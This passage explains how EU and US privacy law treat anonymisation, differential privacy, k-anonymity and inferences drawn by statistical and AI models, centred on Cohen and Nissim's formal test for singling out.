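The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their statistics and models are anonymous. Its explanatory text says that one must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, "such as singling out". In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection authorities, set three tests for anonymisation methods:

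- Singling out: can someone isolate a person's record?
- Linking: can someone connect two records about the same person or group?
- Inference: can someone deduce a characteristic of a person, with significant probability, from other characteristics?

The Working Party judged that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out but not the risks of linkability and inference. For differential privacy, it said that each of the three risks "may not" remain.

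Cohen and Nissim (2019), in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*, replaced these informal verdicts with a mathematical test, at least for singling out. They start from a condition that exactly one person in the dataset meets. Finding one is not enough to show a failure of privacy, because anyone can do it by luck. In a dataset of 365 random people, the condition "born on March 15" matches exactly one person with a probability of about 37%, even if nobody has published anything. A condition that a share w of the population meets isolates one of n people with probability

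n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1).

The chance of matching exactly one person in the data by luck is far lower for a very specific condition, such as being a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and was born on March 15. Cohen and Nissim therefore say that a release permits singling out if it helps an attacker find specific conditions that match exactly one person much more often than by luck.

They prove that differential privacy prevents this. If an attacker chooses a condition without seeing the data, it matches a share w of the dataset on average. If the attacker chooses it after seeing an (ε, δ)-differentially private output, the average share is at most e^ε × w + δ. Isolating someone means matching at least 1/n of the dataset, so the probability of doing so is at most

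n × (e^ε × w + δ).

With 10,000 people, ε = 1, and both w and δ equal to one in ten billion, the bound is about four in a million. At ε = 10.6 it is 4%, and at ε = 19.61 it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability. A company that cites the theorem to support a claim of anonymity therefore needs a small ε.

K-anonymity fails the same test. Suppose a table with k = 5 shows a group of five Dutch-speaking vegan pianists. An attacker adds a condition that one person in five meets, such as having a birthday on one of 73 particular days. The combined condition matches exactly one of the five with probability 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A condition this specific would hardly ever isolate anyone if the attacker chose it without seeing the table. Cohen and Nissim urge regulators to revisit the Working Party's verdicts.

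They do not consider their test a sufficient definition of privacy. It assumes that the people in the dataset are a random sample and that the attacker knows nothing else about them. Some releases also pass the test individually but fail it in combination. For example, a single exact count passes, but if only one pupil at a school was born on March 15, counts of the pupils born that day who smoke, take medication or have a disability reveal that pupil's record.

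Cohen and Nissim do not offer a similar proof for linking. The definition of differential privacy still gives some protection, because it covers outputs that would help someone connect a person to a record elsewhere. The protection is strong if the privacy unit is a person and ε is small. If the unit is a single hospital visit, an attacker might still connect a patient's many visits.

Whether differential privacy passes the inference test depends on how one reads the test. Read literally, it resembles Dalenius's definition, which nearly every useful statistic fails, and regulators cannot have intended a test that strict. If the test covers only what someone can deduce about a person because that person's data went into the release, differential privacy with a small ε passes. The Working Party's wording does not settle which reading is correct.

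The GDPR also gives no maximum ε. *Epsilon-Differential Privacy, and a Two-Step Test for Quantifying Reidentification Risk* (Reitinger and Deshpande, 2023) suggests deriving one from existing law. A court would calculate how much a differentially private result can improve an attacker's guess and compare this with the risk of re-identification that a statute already allows. This would give ε a legal meaning, but only for the risk that comes from a person's own record.

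### AI models and the definition of personal data

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, issued an opinion that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case whether the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. The Board mentions differential privacy as one measure that can reduce this chance, and resistance to attacks such as membership inference as evidence of anonymity.

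This test resembles the one in differential privacy because it concerns the people whose data trained the model. The link between hook turns and Melbourne would not by itself make a language model personal data. But the Board adds that the GDPR still applies when someone uses an anonymous model to process personal data. If a company runs the model on an identifiable user's comments and records that the user lives in Melbourne, it is handling personal data about that user.

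The definition of personal data has also been in dispute. In September 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on comments that an EU agency had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data may be personal for the agency, which can identify the writers, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable means of doing so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar rule into the GDPR, and in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject it. With or without the change, a prediction that a company attaches to a customer it can identify would be personal data, and a general pattern would not.

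### Where the law covers inferences

The EU Court of Justice has protected people against some inferences about them. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian rule that put online the declarations of interests made by heads of publicly funded bodies, including their partners' names. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court gave it the extra protection that the GDPR reserves for sensitive data. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon are health data, even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it ruled that if lenders rely heavily on a credit score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR restricts.

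None of these rulings depends on whose data revealed the pattern. If an insurer in the EU used the smoking study to estimate Mary's risk, the estimate would be personal data about her, even if the study was perfectly anonymous. The GDPR's explanatory text also says that results produced for statistical purposes should not be used to support decisions about a particular person. These rules come close to meeting Mühlhoff's concern, but they allow many predictions that have a legal basis and fall short of the general right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed.

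American law varies much more.

| US law | What it protects | Predictions based on other people's data |
|---|---|---|
| Title 13 (census) | Answers that people give the Census Bureau | Not covered, as the Bureau's defenders read it |
| HIPAA (health privacy) | Health information held by doctors, hospitals, health insurers and their contractors | Covered if one of these makes a prediction about a patient, but not if a retailer does |
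| Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (2008) | Genetic tests and family medical history, against use by health insurers and employers | Covers what relatives' tests and illnesses suggest about a person |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information held by many businesses | Covers inferences used to build a consumer's profile, which the consumer can ask to see |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act (2023) | Consumers' health information outside HIPAA | Covers health facts that an algorithm infers from other data |

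The genetic law protects secrets that leak through relatives' records, the kind that Kifer, Machanavajjhala and Mittal worry about. It restricts what insurers and employers may do with the information, so it needs no assumptions about how strongly the records are related. Washington's law would cover a retailer that labels a customer as pregnant based on her shopping, even if the retailer trained its model with differential privacy.

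California also exempts "deidentified" data, which must not allow anyone to reasonably infer information about a particular consumer. A company might argue that a differentially private model of its customers qualifies because it reveals almost nothing that depends on any one customer's record. A customer could reply that the model predicts her income from her postcode and purchases. The outcome would depend on whether the model is compared with one trained without her data or with no model, which the statute does not specify.
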